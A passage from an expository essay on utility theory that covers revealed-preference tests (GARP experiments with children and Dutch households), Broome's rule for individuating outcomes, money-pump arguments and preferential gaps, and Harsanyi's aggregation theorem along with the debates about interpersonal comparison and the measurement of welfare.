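Now suppose that on Tuesday she had bought 2 loaves and 6 cartons, which also cost 10. She could have bought Monday's basket for 8, so she prefers the new one. But on Monday the new one would have cost 14, which was more than she spent, so there is no conflict. The numbers U₁ = 10, U₂ = 13 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities. To get a utility function, we take the smaller of the two right-hand sides for each possible basket of x loaves and y cartons:

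u(x, y) = min(x + 2y, 2x + y + 3).

On Monday a basket costs x + 2y, so nothing she can afford for 10 has a utility above 10, and the basket she bought has exactly 10. On Tuesday a basket costs 2x + y, so nothing she can afford has a utility above 13, and the basket she bought has exactly 13.

Other utility functions also fit these two purchases, but if we commit to this one, it gives us predictions about new cases that could be wrong. For example, it implies that if she has 9 to spend and both prices are 1, she will buy 3 loaves and 6 cartons.

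Afriat also devised what is now called the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly purchases violate the axiom. Buying x counts as revealing a preference for it over y only if y cost no more than some fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e for which the remaining preferences satisfy GARP. The original shopper spent 10 on each basket when the other cost 8, so her index is 0.8. Economists usually interpret this as wasting 20 per cent of her money, because for 8 she could have bought the basket that her other purchase suggests she preferred.

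Two purchases are a weak test, however. If she had no preferences and picked a point at random on each day's budget line, she would violate GARP only if she bought fewer than 3⅓ loaves on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ cartons on Tuesday. Each has a probability of ⅓, so she would still pass the test eight times out of nine.

### Testing children, students and Dutch households

Data from real shops often provide just as weak a test, because prices change too little to produce conflicting choices, and people's tastes may change between purchases. Experimenters can vary prices more and avoid the problem of changing tastes by asking people for many choices in one session, then giving them one of those choices, picked at random.

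Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, did this with potato chips and fruit juice. Their participants were schoolchildren in Eugene, Oregon, and economics undergraduates. Each participant received 11 pages, and each page listed three to seven combinations of bags of chips and boxes of juice. Participants circled their favourite on every page, could revise their answers, and took home what they had chosen on one of the pages. For comparison, the researchers simulated people who chose at random, picking each combination as often as the real participants had.

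| Group | People | Average number of choices that violated GARP | Average efficiency index | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 years old | 31 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choosers | 10,000 | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Many people fail the test, but even the youngest children did much better than chance. Sixth graders who scored higher on a mathematics test were not significantly more consistent.

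Harbaugh and colleagues first tried using economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison group. These participants knew the theory and later said they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred. Most chose extreme combinations because they knew this would keep their choices consistent. Their choices fitted a utility function, but the function wasn't a good guide to which snacks they liked.

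The share of people who violate GARP depends on the test. Reinhard Sippel gave 42 students ten budgets to spend on eight goods, and 24 of them violated it. When James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 students to divide money between themselves and another person under eight budgets, only 9 per cent violated it.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a much larger experiment online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, with the rate of exchange between the accounts varying at random. At the end, the computer picked a round at random and one of its two accounts with equal probability, and participants were paid €0.25 for every point in that account. The average index was 0.881. It was 3.3 percentage points lower for people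 with low incomes than for those with high incomes, and 5.1 percentage points lower for old people than for young people.

The index also predicted wealth outside the experiment. Among households with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index of the person who managed the finances was associated with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. This correlation doesn't prove that consistency makes people wealthier, but it couldn't exist if every possible set of choices passed the test, because everyone would then score 1.

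A person can get a perfect consistency score and still choose badly. Twenty-nine participants put all their points in the same account almost every time. Someone who always does this is perfectly consistent, because she maximizes the number of points in that account. But if a budget offers at most 50 points in her favourite account and 100 in the other, she takes an even chance of 50 points when she could have had an even chance of 100. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices with the accounts swapped, since equally likely accounts should be interchangeable. The average index fell to 0.733. The extra requirement excludes more behaviour, but it comes from a judgement about what is reasonable to want, not from consistency alone.

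In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) doubts that the index measures degrees of rationality. He shows that one person can have less stable preferences than another and still get a higher score, and he questions the interpretation of the index as wasted income. The bread and milk example shows how much the score depends on prices. Suppose the shopper buys the same two baskets, but the more expensive good costs 1.1 instead of 2. Each day she now spends 6.4 when she could buy the other basket for 6.2, so her index rises from 0.8 to about 0.97, even though she reverses her preference just as completely.

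Researchers have also looked for utility functions in the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. More capable models had fewer cyclic preferences (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A), and their choices better fit a utility function that allowed for random error. Cycles were possible only because the researchers had fixed the list of outcomes. If they had counted "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different outcomes, no model could have produced a cycle.

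### Maurice's holidays

The bread and milk shopper can make the same excuse by saying that four cartons of milk are a treat when milk is expensive and a chore to carry home when it is cheap. The same basket then counts as a different option on Monday than on Tuesday, so her choices no longer conflict.

Sometimes an excuse like this is good. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses John Broome's example of a traveller called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could be climbing.

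These preferences go round in a circle, so no utility function over the three holidays fits them. But Maurice doesn't seem irrational, and we can describe his options more finely. He likes staying at home when it isn't cowardly and dislikes it when it is. His ranking is then:

1. home, without cowardice
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, with cowardice

This ranking is transitive, and it fits all three choices.

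Broome saw that splitting outcomes can remove any cycle of preferences in the same way. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, who cares only about the return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. If we split Fiat in two, the ranking is again transitive: Fiat when the alternative is Renault, then Renault, then Volkswagen, then Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If we may always split outcomes like this, nobody's preferences can violate transitivity.

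### Broome's rule

Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only when the difference could rationally justify preferring one to the other. We can exclude the same behaviour by letting Maurice and Herb split outcomes as finely as they like but requiring them to be indifferent between two outcomes when the difference couldn't justify a preference.

If it really would be cowardly for Maurice to stay at home when he could go climbing, he has a reason to care whether climbing was an option, so he may treat staying at home with that option and staying at home without it as different outcomes. Herb wants only a good return, and Fiat shares pay the same whether or not he could have bought Volkswagen. He therefore has no justification for treating buying Fiat as two different outcomes, so his preferences are irrational.

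The rule restores some content to transitivity, but it also makes some preferences irrational by themselves, such as preferring one of two outcomes that differ only in some way that doesn't matter. Broome used the rule to argue against moderate Humeans, who think that people may prefer anything to anything as long as their preferences are consistent. Piper reached much the same conclusion by arguing that utility theory needs limits on people's ends.

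We also need to know which differences matter. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice will watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home, and will feel silly doing so if he has just turned down a mountaineering trip. To decide whether feeling silly justifies treating this as a different outcome, we have to know whether it makes staying at home worse for him. Filipović thinks we can't settle that without already knowing whether Maurice may rationally distinguish the outcomes. If feeling silly counts, it is also hard to say why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat when he could have a Volkswagen doesn't.

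This leaves the rule incomplete but not empty. Anyone who specifies in advance that cowardice matters and the name of a rejected share doesn't will sometimes have to call people irrational. The danger, as with accounts of welfare, is that someone who decides which differences matter only after seeing the choices can excuse any choice. Filipović raises a harder problem by asking why Herb should give up the option he values more just to satisfy the rule, if he really does hate buying Fiat in those circumstances.

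Dreier proposes a test that relies on Maurice's own attitudes. We ask Maurice to imagine staying at home with Rome as the only alternative, and to compare that with mountaineering. Nobody could face this choice, since mountaineering would then be an alternative too. But Maurice can say which he would prefer, and if his complaint about cowardice is sincere, he should prefer staying at home. If he says he would still rather go mountaineering, or that he hadn't noticed his preferences were circular, they are irrational.

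This test can exclude some people, but only because of what they say or think, since no actual choice can reveal a preference between options that can't occur together. It also seems too lenient. Herb can pass by sincerely saying that he would prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen, though Filipović thinks his preferences are no less circular than before.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, raises another problem using the example of a traveller called Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she chooses home over Rome. Her reasons seem as good as Maurice's, but she fails Dreier's test because she prefers the mountains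 to home whatever the alternatives are. We could fix this by asking her about Rome instead, but then we would need to know which outcome to split before testing her.

Mamou thinks decision theory takes the description of the options as given. Before we apply it, we must include in that description everything that matters to the person, and a separate theory should specify how. This prevents people from changing the description after they have chosen. But a description that includes everything that matters to Herb also includes his hatred. We can use decision theory to fault him only if someone describes his options without that hatred.

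### Preferring simple functions

We could look for the simplest description of what a person seems to want, instead of judging which differences ought to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that we could trade off simplicity against fit, taking into account the person's whole web of preferences and not just one set of choices.

This doesn't help if we look only at Maurice's three choices, because "home when the alternative is mountaineering" is no simpler than "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". But if Maurice dislikes cowardice in general, we should also expect him to speak up when a bully insults his friend and to admit his mistakes to his boss. One assumption then accounts for many choices, and we can check it against new ones. If Herb's feelings about car makers don't affect anything else he does, each feeling explains only the choice that led us to assume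 he had it.

Many utility functions constructed over histories are also open to the objection that they are not simple. If an agent's actions follow no pattern, the function that assigns 1 to each of them is as long as a list of all the agent's actions, and we can use it to predict the next action only because that action is already in it. Shah suggests that an agent that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it probably does pursue goals, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

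But simplicity doesn't exclude all the trivial functions. "Score 1 for twitching and 0 for anything else" is about as simple as a utility function can be. It makes a definite prediction, that the robot will twitch again, but it doesn't identify any purpose behind the twitching. So a preference for simple functions can stop utility theory from being vacuous without ensuring that utility has much to do with goals, let alone welfare.

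We also have to decide how much weight to give simplicity against fit. Suppose a simple function fits 23 of someone's 25 choices, and a more complicated one fits all 25. We can say that she made two mistakes, or that she has complicated tastes. Her choices are compatible with both, and someone who can decide how to weigh simplicity against fit after seeing them can give either answer. Simplicity may also depend on the language we use. If we had a single word for "home when mountaineering was available", Maurice's ranking would be shorter to write down.

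Broome's rule and the preference for simple functions also serve different purposes. A man might have a simple and stable desire to own only saucers that other people have touched on a Tuesday. This desire would predict his behaviour well, so someone forecasting what he buys should include it, but someone using Broome's rule would still ask whether it is rational to care about that.

### Money pumps

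A common argument for being consistent is that inconsistent people can lose money for nothing. Suppose Herb owns Volkswagen shares but prefers Renault, so he pays €1 to exchange them. He prefers Fiat to Renault, so he pays another €1 to switch again. He also prefers Volkswagen to Fiat, so he pays a third €1 to return to Volkswagen. He now has the shares he started with and €3 less. This is called a money pump, and Choi and colleagues cite the possibility of one as a reason to treat GARP as a test of good decisions.

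A money pump works only if Herb ends up with something he regards as the same as what he had at the start. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an airline could claim to have money-pumped its passengers. They pay to fly somewhere and pay again to fly home, ending up where they began with less money, but they don't mind because they wanted the trip. Herb might not mind either if he enjoyed the trading. We therefore can't use a money pump to decide how to describe the outcomes, because we have to describe them before we can tell whether the trades left him worse off.

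The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a different objection, which applies even when the description is fixed. To fit a utility function, a person's preferences have to be complete as well as transitive. A woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she might still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

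Defenders of completeness describe a money pump for her too. She starts with the egg and a dollar. She doesn't prefer these to the album, so she might trade them for it. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she might then trade the album for the egg. She would then have lost a dollar and gained nothing.

Thornley replies that nothing forces her to make both exchanges. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. This doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley argues that the policy protects her from every money pump of this kind, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can work out how she will respond to them.

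If this is right, people can avoid exposing themselves to a sure loss even when no utility function represents their preferences. It also weakens the case for the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given money-pump arguments for those conditions too, but Thornley notes that these arguments assume completeness.

A defender of completeness can reply that people with gaps may miss out on gains even if nobody can pump money out of them. Suppose the woman rates her possessions separately for market value and sentimental value, and prefers one thing to another only if it is better in one respect and no worse in the other. Tomorrow she will toss a coin. If it lands heads, she can give up 1 unit of sentimental value for 3 of market value. If it lands tails, she can give up 1 unit of market value for 3 of sentimental value. She has a gap in both cases, so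 she may refuse either offer, and Thornley's policy allows her to.

But if she plans today to accept whichever offer comes up, she can expect to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 unit of each kind of value, whereas if she plans to refuse, she can expect to gain nothing. So accepting is the better plan if she judges gambles by their expected value in each respect. She would also accept either offer if she had complete preferences and treated a unit of sentimental value as worth between a third of a unit and three units of market value.

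Thornley could answer that she can adopt this plan and keep her gaps, since her preferences never required her to refuse it. That seems right, but then her choices tomorrow will fit a utility function even though her preferences don't. Someone who sees only her choices could infer an exchange rate between money and sentiment that she has never had.

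## Adding the utilities of different people: Harsanyi's theorem

Anyone who chooses for a group also needs exchange rates, because she has to decide how large a gain to Ann makes up for a given loss to Bob. Utilitarians add up everybody's welfare, but the early ones gave hardly any argument for adding. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes that Bentham simply tells his readers to sum the numbers and that Mill says little more. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for addition instead of assuming it.

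### The theorem and its proof

Take a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries over outcomes. In the version Greaves discusses, Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, meets the same conditions.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

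Economists call the third premise the ex ante Pareto principle, because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. (Harsanyi himself wrote about preferences, which comes to the same thing if whatever people prefer is better for them.)

The first two premises give each person i a utility function uᵢ and the overall ranking a utility function U. The theorem is that there are positive weights aᵢ for which, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking,

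U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x).

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a simple proof of this using fruit and coin tosses. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we set the utility of a banana at 1 and of a coconut at 0 for each of them. Suppose an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, so its utility for her is 0.6. Suppose also that a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. On the overall scale, giving each of them a banana scores 1 and giving each of them a coconut scores 0. We want to find the score x of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

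Let a be the overall utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and b the overall utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, an apple for Ann is exactly as good for each of them as a 60 per cent chance of a banana for Ann. By the Pareto principle, the two are equally good overall, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has an overall utility of 0.6a. In the same way, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has an overall utility of 0.5b.

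Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. The two tosses are therefore equally good for each of them, and so equally good overall:

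½x + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.6a + ½ × 0.5b.

So x = 0.6a + 0.5b, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. The same steps work for other fruit and for larger groups.

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on the same assumption without stating it, as Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. Several authors have since published other proofs, including a recent one in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026). The theorem still holds without the assumption, but the weights may not be unique. If Ann and Bob share everything and have identical utilities, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same ranking of outcomes as weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

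### Fair chances

The premises allow people to like any fruit, but they restrict how we may take equality into account. In the first coin toss, Ann and Bob either both get fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, one of them always does better than the other. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first toss, but the premises imply that the two are equally good.

Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) raised a similar problem about fairness. In a common version of his example, two patients, Ann and Bob, have an equal claim to one kidney. Suppose the recipient gets a utility of 1, the other patient gets 0, and each patient has a weight of ½. Giving the kidney to either patient has an overall utility of ½. Tossing a coin has an overall utility of ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, which is no better than giving the kidney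 to Ann. But tossing the coin seems fairer. Diamond thought that a society could reasonably prefer the coin toss, and so violate the independence condition, even if every member satisfies it.

Defenders of the theorem can reply that the example ignores the difference between losing a fair toss and being passed over. If being passed over makes Bob's life worse by 0.1, giving the kidney directly to Ann has an overall utility of ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.45. The toss still has 0.5, so it is better, and all three premises hold.

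This reply splits outcomes, as Maurice did with his holidays, but unfair treatment is at least a plausible reason to care about the difference. It is harder to show that the unfairness is bad for Bob. If he never learns how the surgeon chose, a defender of the reply has to say that his life went worse anyway. The defender could instead say that the unfairness was bad without being bad for anyone, but that would violate the Pareto principle.

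Diamond's view also runs into a problem after the coin is tossed. Suppose it lands heads, so Ann should get the kidney. The surgeon could give it to her or toss again. If tossing is always better than choosing directly, the surgeon should keep tossing and will never operate. To avoid this, the surgeon has to treat "Ann gets it after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Ann gets it without one". But then she no longer needs to violate independence.

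### When people disagree about the facts

The Pareto principle is less attractive when people have different beliefs. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it won't. They make a bet in which the winner gains 1 unit of welfare, the loser loses 1, and each pays a fee worth 0.1. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7, although together they are certain to lose 0.2. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whom Greaves cites, argue that people's beliefs about the facts don't deserve the same deference as their tastes, over which they are sovereign.

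Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem by using the same probabilities for everyone. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends it to people who consider many probability distributions and may find some options incomparable. If their preferences are diverse enough, the planner's utility function is still a weighted sum of theirs. But if no distribution is among the most plausible ones for everybody, the planner has to disregard somebody's preferences.

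### What the weights leave open

Suppose option A gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob a utility of 4, while option B gives Ann 6 and Bob 9. The totals are 14 and 15, so B is better. If we triple the numbers on Ann's scale, the totals become 34 and 27, and A is better. As with the travellers to Cardiff and Bangkok, this changes only the unit, not anyone's preferences. A is better whenever one of Ann's original units counts for more than 1¼ of Bob's, and Harsanyi's premises don't determine whether it does.

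Even so, leaving the weights open doesn't let us justify every choice. Suppose there is also an option C, which gives Ann 7 and Bob 5. It is better for Bob than A and better for Ann than B. But C's total is at least as high as A's only if a unit of Ann's utility counts for at most a third of a unit of Bob's, and at least as high as B's only if it counts for at least four units of Bob's. No weights meet both conditions, so C never has the highest total. This is because an even chance of A or B has an expected utility of 8 for Ann and 6.5 for Bob, which is better for both of them than C.

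In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticized total utilitarianism, which adds up welfare instead of averaging it, as an arbitrary sum of ill-defined objects. He argued that real people don't maximize expected utility, so it is unclear whether utilitarians should add up functions based on people's actual preferences, the preferences they ought to have, or their happiness. And once we have the functions, we can divide one of them by a billion without changing the preferences it represents.

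Armstrong is right that preferences alone don't supply a common unit, but he allows that a theory can include its own method of comparison. Bentham's theory was meant to include one, since a given amount of pleasure is supposed to be the same amount whoever feels it. The charge is also that the theory is arbitrary, not that it is empty, since someone who triples Ann's scale for no reason still has to choose A over B.

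### Ways of comparing scales

Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utility so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then adds the utilities together. Karni and Weymark have given conditions under which everyone gets equal weight in such a sum. Armstrong recommends a similar adjustment as a first attempt at combining rival moral theories. The method is easy to apply, but it gives someone who has little at stake the same 0-to-1 range as someone who might be tortured.

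It can also make the result depend on options that nobody would choose. If A and B are the only options, Ann's scale runs from 6 to 10 and Bob's from 4 to 9. Each option is best for one person and worst for the other, so A and B tie. Adding a third option can break the tie in favor of either one.

| Options used to set the scales | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, and an option giving Ann 0 and Bob 4 | 1 | 1.6 |
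| A, B, and an option giving Ann 6 and Bob −6 | 1.67 | 1 |

In both cases the new option has a total of 0. We could prevent this by using one large, fixed set of outcomes for every decision, but then we would have to justify that set.

Hedonists can look for a unit in experience instead. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If a pay rise takes Ann through ten such steps and Bob through five, Ann gains twice as much. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, this implies that more sensitive people gain more from the same improvement in their circumstances. The method also assumes that one person's smallest perceptible step is worth as much as another's. Hormone levels or the firing rates of neurons may not provide a common unit of pleasure, because the same physical change could affect two people's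 welfare differently.

Harsanyi suggested in 1953 that we imagine an observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society and would take on that person's tastes. If she satisfies expected utility theory, she will rank outcomes by a sum of people's utilities. But to choose between a chance of being Ann with an apple and a chance of being Bob with a strawberry, she needs to know how those two lives compare. So the thought experiment may help us be impartial, but it doesn't provide a way to compare people's lives.

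In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) define a common unit more generally, as a change to the outcome that raises everyone's utility by the same amount from any starting point. We must be able to describe this change without mentioning anyone's preferences. For example, if everyone's utility is the amount of money in the outcome plus some function of everything else, then adding a euro raises each person's utility by 1, so a euro can serve as the unit.

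With lotteries, the unit can be a shift of probability from one prize to another. Suppose the prizes are €0, €50 and €100, with utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 for Ann and 0, 0.3 and 1 for Bob. A shift from €0 to €100 is worth 1 to each of them, so if we use it as the unit, their weights are equal. A shift from €0 to €50 is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.3 to Bob, so if we use that instead, Bob needs three times Ann's weight for the unit to count equally for both. Caradonna and Raines conclude that Harsanyi's weights are indeterminate because there are many possible units, and that choosing one requires further economic or moral considerations.

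Another proposal gets the comparisons from our moral judgements. The philosopher Jacob Nebel attributes this view to Broome's book *Weighing Goods*. On this view, when we judge that a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Bob, we also determine which benefit is larger. This means that nobody can give a benefit more weight than its size warrants. Suppose a planner triples Ann's weight because Ann is her cousin. We would like to say that she is giving too much weight to a modest benefit, but if the weights define the size of the benefits, she can answer that Ann's benefit is three times as large, and her choice maximizes total welfare by definition.

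Harsanyi didn't think his theorem required a prior method of comparing people's utilities. He argued that a rational and impartial person has to act *as if* she compared them, even if she lacks the facts to do so objectively. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Nebel agrees that the theorem holds without such comparisons, and he denies that the premises tacitly assume or imply them. A courier company can charge €2 per kilogram plus €1 per metre without claiming that a kilogram is twice as much of anything as a metre. But the resulting price isn't a total of weight and length, and a utilitarian wants a total of welfare.

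If we can tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off, impartiality can determine the weights. Suppose they are equally well off when both have a utility of 0, and also when Ann has 10 and Bob has 30. Impartiality implies that it doesn't matter which of them has the better life. So (10, 0), with Ann's utility first, is as good as (0, 30), and one of Ann's units must count as much as three of Bob's. In the earlier example, tripling Ann's scale would then be correct, and A would be better than B.

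### Sen and Weymark's objection

Nebel (2023) stresses in *The Sum of Well-Being* that adding people's welfare presupposes much more than numbers we can compare from one person to another. We need to know how large the differences in welfare are, not just who is better off. Suppose one outcome gives two people welfare levels of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The totals are 100 and 72, so adding welfare favours the first outcome. If we take square roots before adding, the totals are 10 and 12, which favours the second.

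Amartya Sen used this possibility to argue that Harsanyi hadn't derived utilitarianism, and the economist John Weymark later developed the objection formally. Suppose the value of a lottery for each person depends on the expected square root of welfare. Then 36 for sure is better than an even chance of 100 or 0, because the square root of 36 is 6, while the lottery's expected square root is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. This ranking satisfies expected utility theory, so the square roots are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and these are what we add under Harsanyi's theorem. If 100, 36 and 0 are people's actual levels of welfare, the outcome with the greatest total welfare isn't the best one, and utilitarianism is false.

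The same preferences also have other numerical representations. We could square the expected square root, giving the lottery 25 and the certain outcome 36. Any welfare level received for certain then gets its original number, and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) explains the objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's conclusion requires cardinal utility. The expected-utility form picks out the square roots, but that doesn't show that they measure welfare.

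Harsanyi's reply to Sen, which Greaves quotes, was mostly impatient. He thought that if social choices maximize a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". But whether we call them welfare affects which moral theory we have. Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the original numbers measure welfare, adding their square roots is a prioritarian rule, because raising someone from 0 to 36 adds 6 to the total, while the larger gain from 36 to 100 adds only 4. If the square roots themselves measure welfare, the levels are 10, 6 and 0, and adding them is utilitarian.

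Both descriptions give the same verdict in every case. To decide between them, we would need to know whether going from 36 to 100 is a larger gain in welfare than going from 0 to 36, and we can't find that out from the rule. Without an independent measure of welfare, there is no answer to whether the rule is utilitarian or gives priority to the worse off.

The theorem still constrains which views about risk and inequality we can hold together. Suppose again that 36 for sure is better for a person than an even chance of 100 or 0, and that a coin toss decides which of two people gets 100 and which gets 0. Each of them would be better off with 36 for sure, so by the Pareto principle (36, 36) is better than the toss. Impartiality implies that (100, 0) and (0, 100) are equally good, so the toss is exactly as good as (100, 0). Therefore (36, 36) is better than (100, 0).

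If what matters for an individual is expected welfare, however, the even chance is better, because its expected value is 50. The same reasoning then makes (100, 0) better than (36, 36). Someone who accepts the gamble for one person but prefers the equal outcome for two must reject one of the premises. Some philosophers do this by restricting the Pareto principle to outcomes that are certain.

Caradonna and Raines offer some support for Harsanyi's choice of utilities. They prove that in a sufficiently diverse group whose members all satisfy expected utility theory, the only utility functions with a common unit are suitably scaled expected utilities, their logarithms, and mixtures of the two, which rules out the square roots of expected utilities.

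But logarithms do, and adding them amounts to multiplying the utilities, which favours equality. Utilities of 99 and 1 have a larger sum than 36 and 36 but a much smaller product (99 against 1,296). The product rule violates Harsanyi's requirement that the overall ranking satisfy expected utility theory, so his theorem excludes it. Caradonna and Raines also say they aren't claiming to measure the happiness people actually experience. Their result limits which scales we can compare but doesn't establish which of them measures welfare.

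### Greaves's reply

Greaves accepts that the theorem yields at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Her defence of Harsanyi concerns the size of welfare differences within one person's life. She thinks Sen's question of whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures welfare has no determinate answer, because the word "welfare" didn't refer to one precise quantity before decision theory.

Sen seemed to think that we can know the size of welfare differences by introspection. Harsanyi behaved as if a quantity were meaningless without a way to measure it. Greaves rejects both views. "Mass" is meaningful even though physicists can't define it by a measurement that makes no use of other theoretical ideas such as force. But claiming to know intuitively whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has used before, doesn't give the question a meaning.

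Greaves's main comparison is between welfare and the size of cubic packages. We can easily tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. A cube twice as big would need a doorway twice as wide on the first meaning, about 1.41 times as wide on the second and about 1.26 times as wide on the third. We can't tell which meaning is correct from how we ordinarily use "bigger". Greaves thinks "welfare" was similar, in that people agreed well enough about which lives were better but hadn't settled how to measure the differences.

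She also uses an example from the philosopher Hartry Field. Newtonian physicists believed that mass doesn't depend on velocity and that momentum is mass times velocity. In special relativity, no single quantity fits both descriptions. Rest mass fits only the first, and relativistic mass fits only the second. Field argued that the Newtonians' word "mass" didn't determinately refer to either. Modern textbooks define "mass" as one of the two, which makes the word more precise without changing the subject.

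Greaves suggests that Harsanyi should have done the same. He could have stipulated that differences in welfare are differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, then used his theorem to show that utilitarianism, understood in this way, follows from his premises. A stipulation has to preserve whatever was already definitely true. For example, nobody can end poverty by redefining "the eradication of poverty" as owning a particle accelerator. Greaves thinks the stipulation about welfare meets this condition.

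Greaves also considers whether "welfare" already had a precise meaning. On the approach she uses, the correct interpretation of a word makes most of what people say with it true or reasonable, and isn't contrived. A scale based on brain states might be natural, but equal steps on it might not matter equally. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale at least comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, so it reflects how much each change matters. The square root of that scale would be more contrived. Greaves tentatively concludes that the meaning of "welfare" either already matched the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale or was indeterminate between that scale and others. Harsanyi's use of the word is acceptable in both cases.

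Broome reached a similar position earlier. He considered what he called Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one lottery is better for someone than another if and only if it gives them higher expected welfare. This looks implausible if we already know how much welfare each outcome contains, because it implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is as good as keeping what you have. But Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of *how much* better one thing is than another. If we don't, we can use the hypothesis to define amounts of welfare. For example, if an apple for certain is as good for someone as an even chance of a banana or a coconut, then the welfare they get from the apple is by definition halfway between what they get from the other two.

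Greaves suspects Broome may think "welfare" originally indicated only an order. In that case, using the word for a precise quantity would revise its meaning rather than make it more precise. Weymark discusses a related proposal from Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark grants that it draws attention to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it gives Harsanyi's conclusion an adequate normative basis.

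### Looking for an independent measure

The best response to Greaves and Broome is to measure welfare without using lotteries. One candidate measure is time. Suppose 100, 36 and 0 are numbers of further years of good life. Someone might prefer 36 years for certain to an even chance of 100 or none, and still say that 100 years would do him more than twice as much good as 36. In his view, the gamble is bad because it is too risky. Greaves and Broome could say instead that the later years add less to his welfare. The time method rules this out by assuming that every year adds the same amount.

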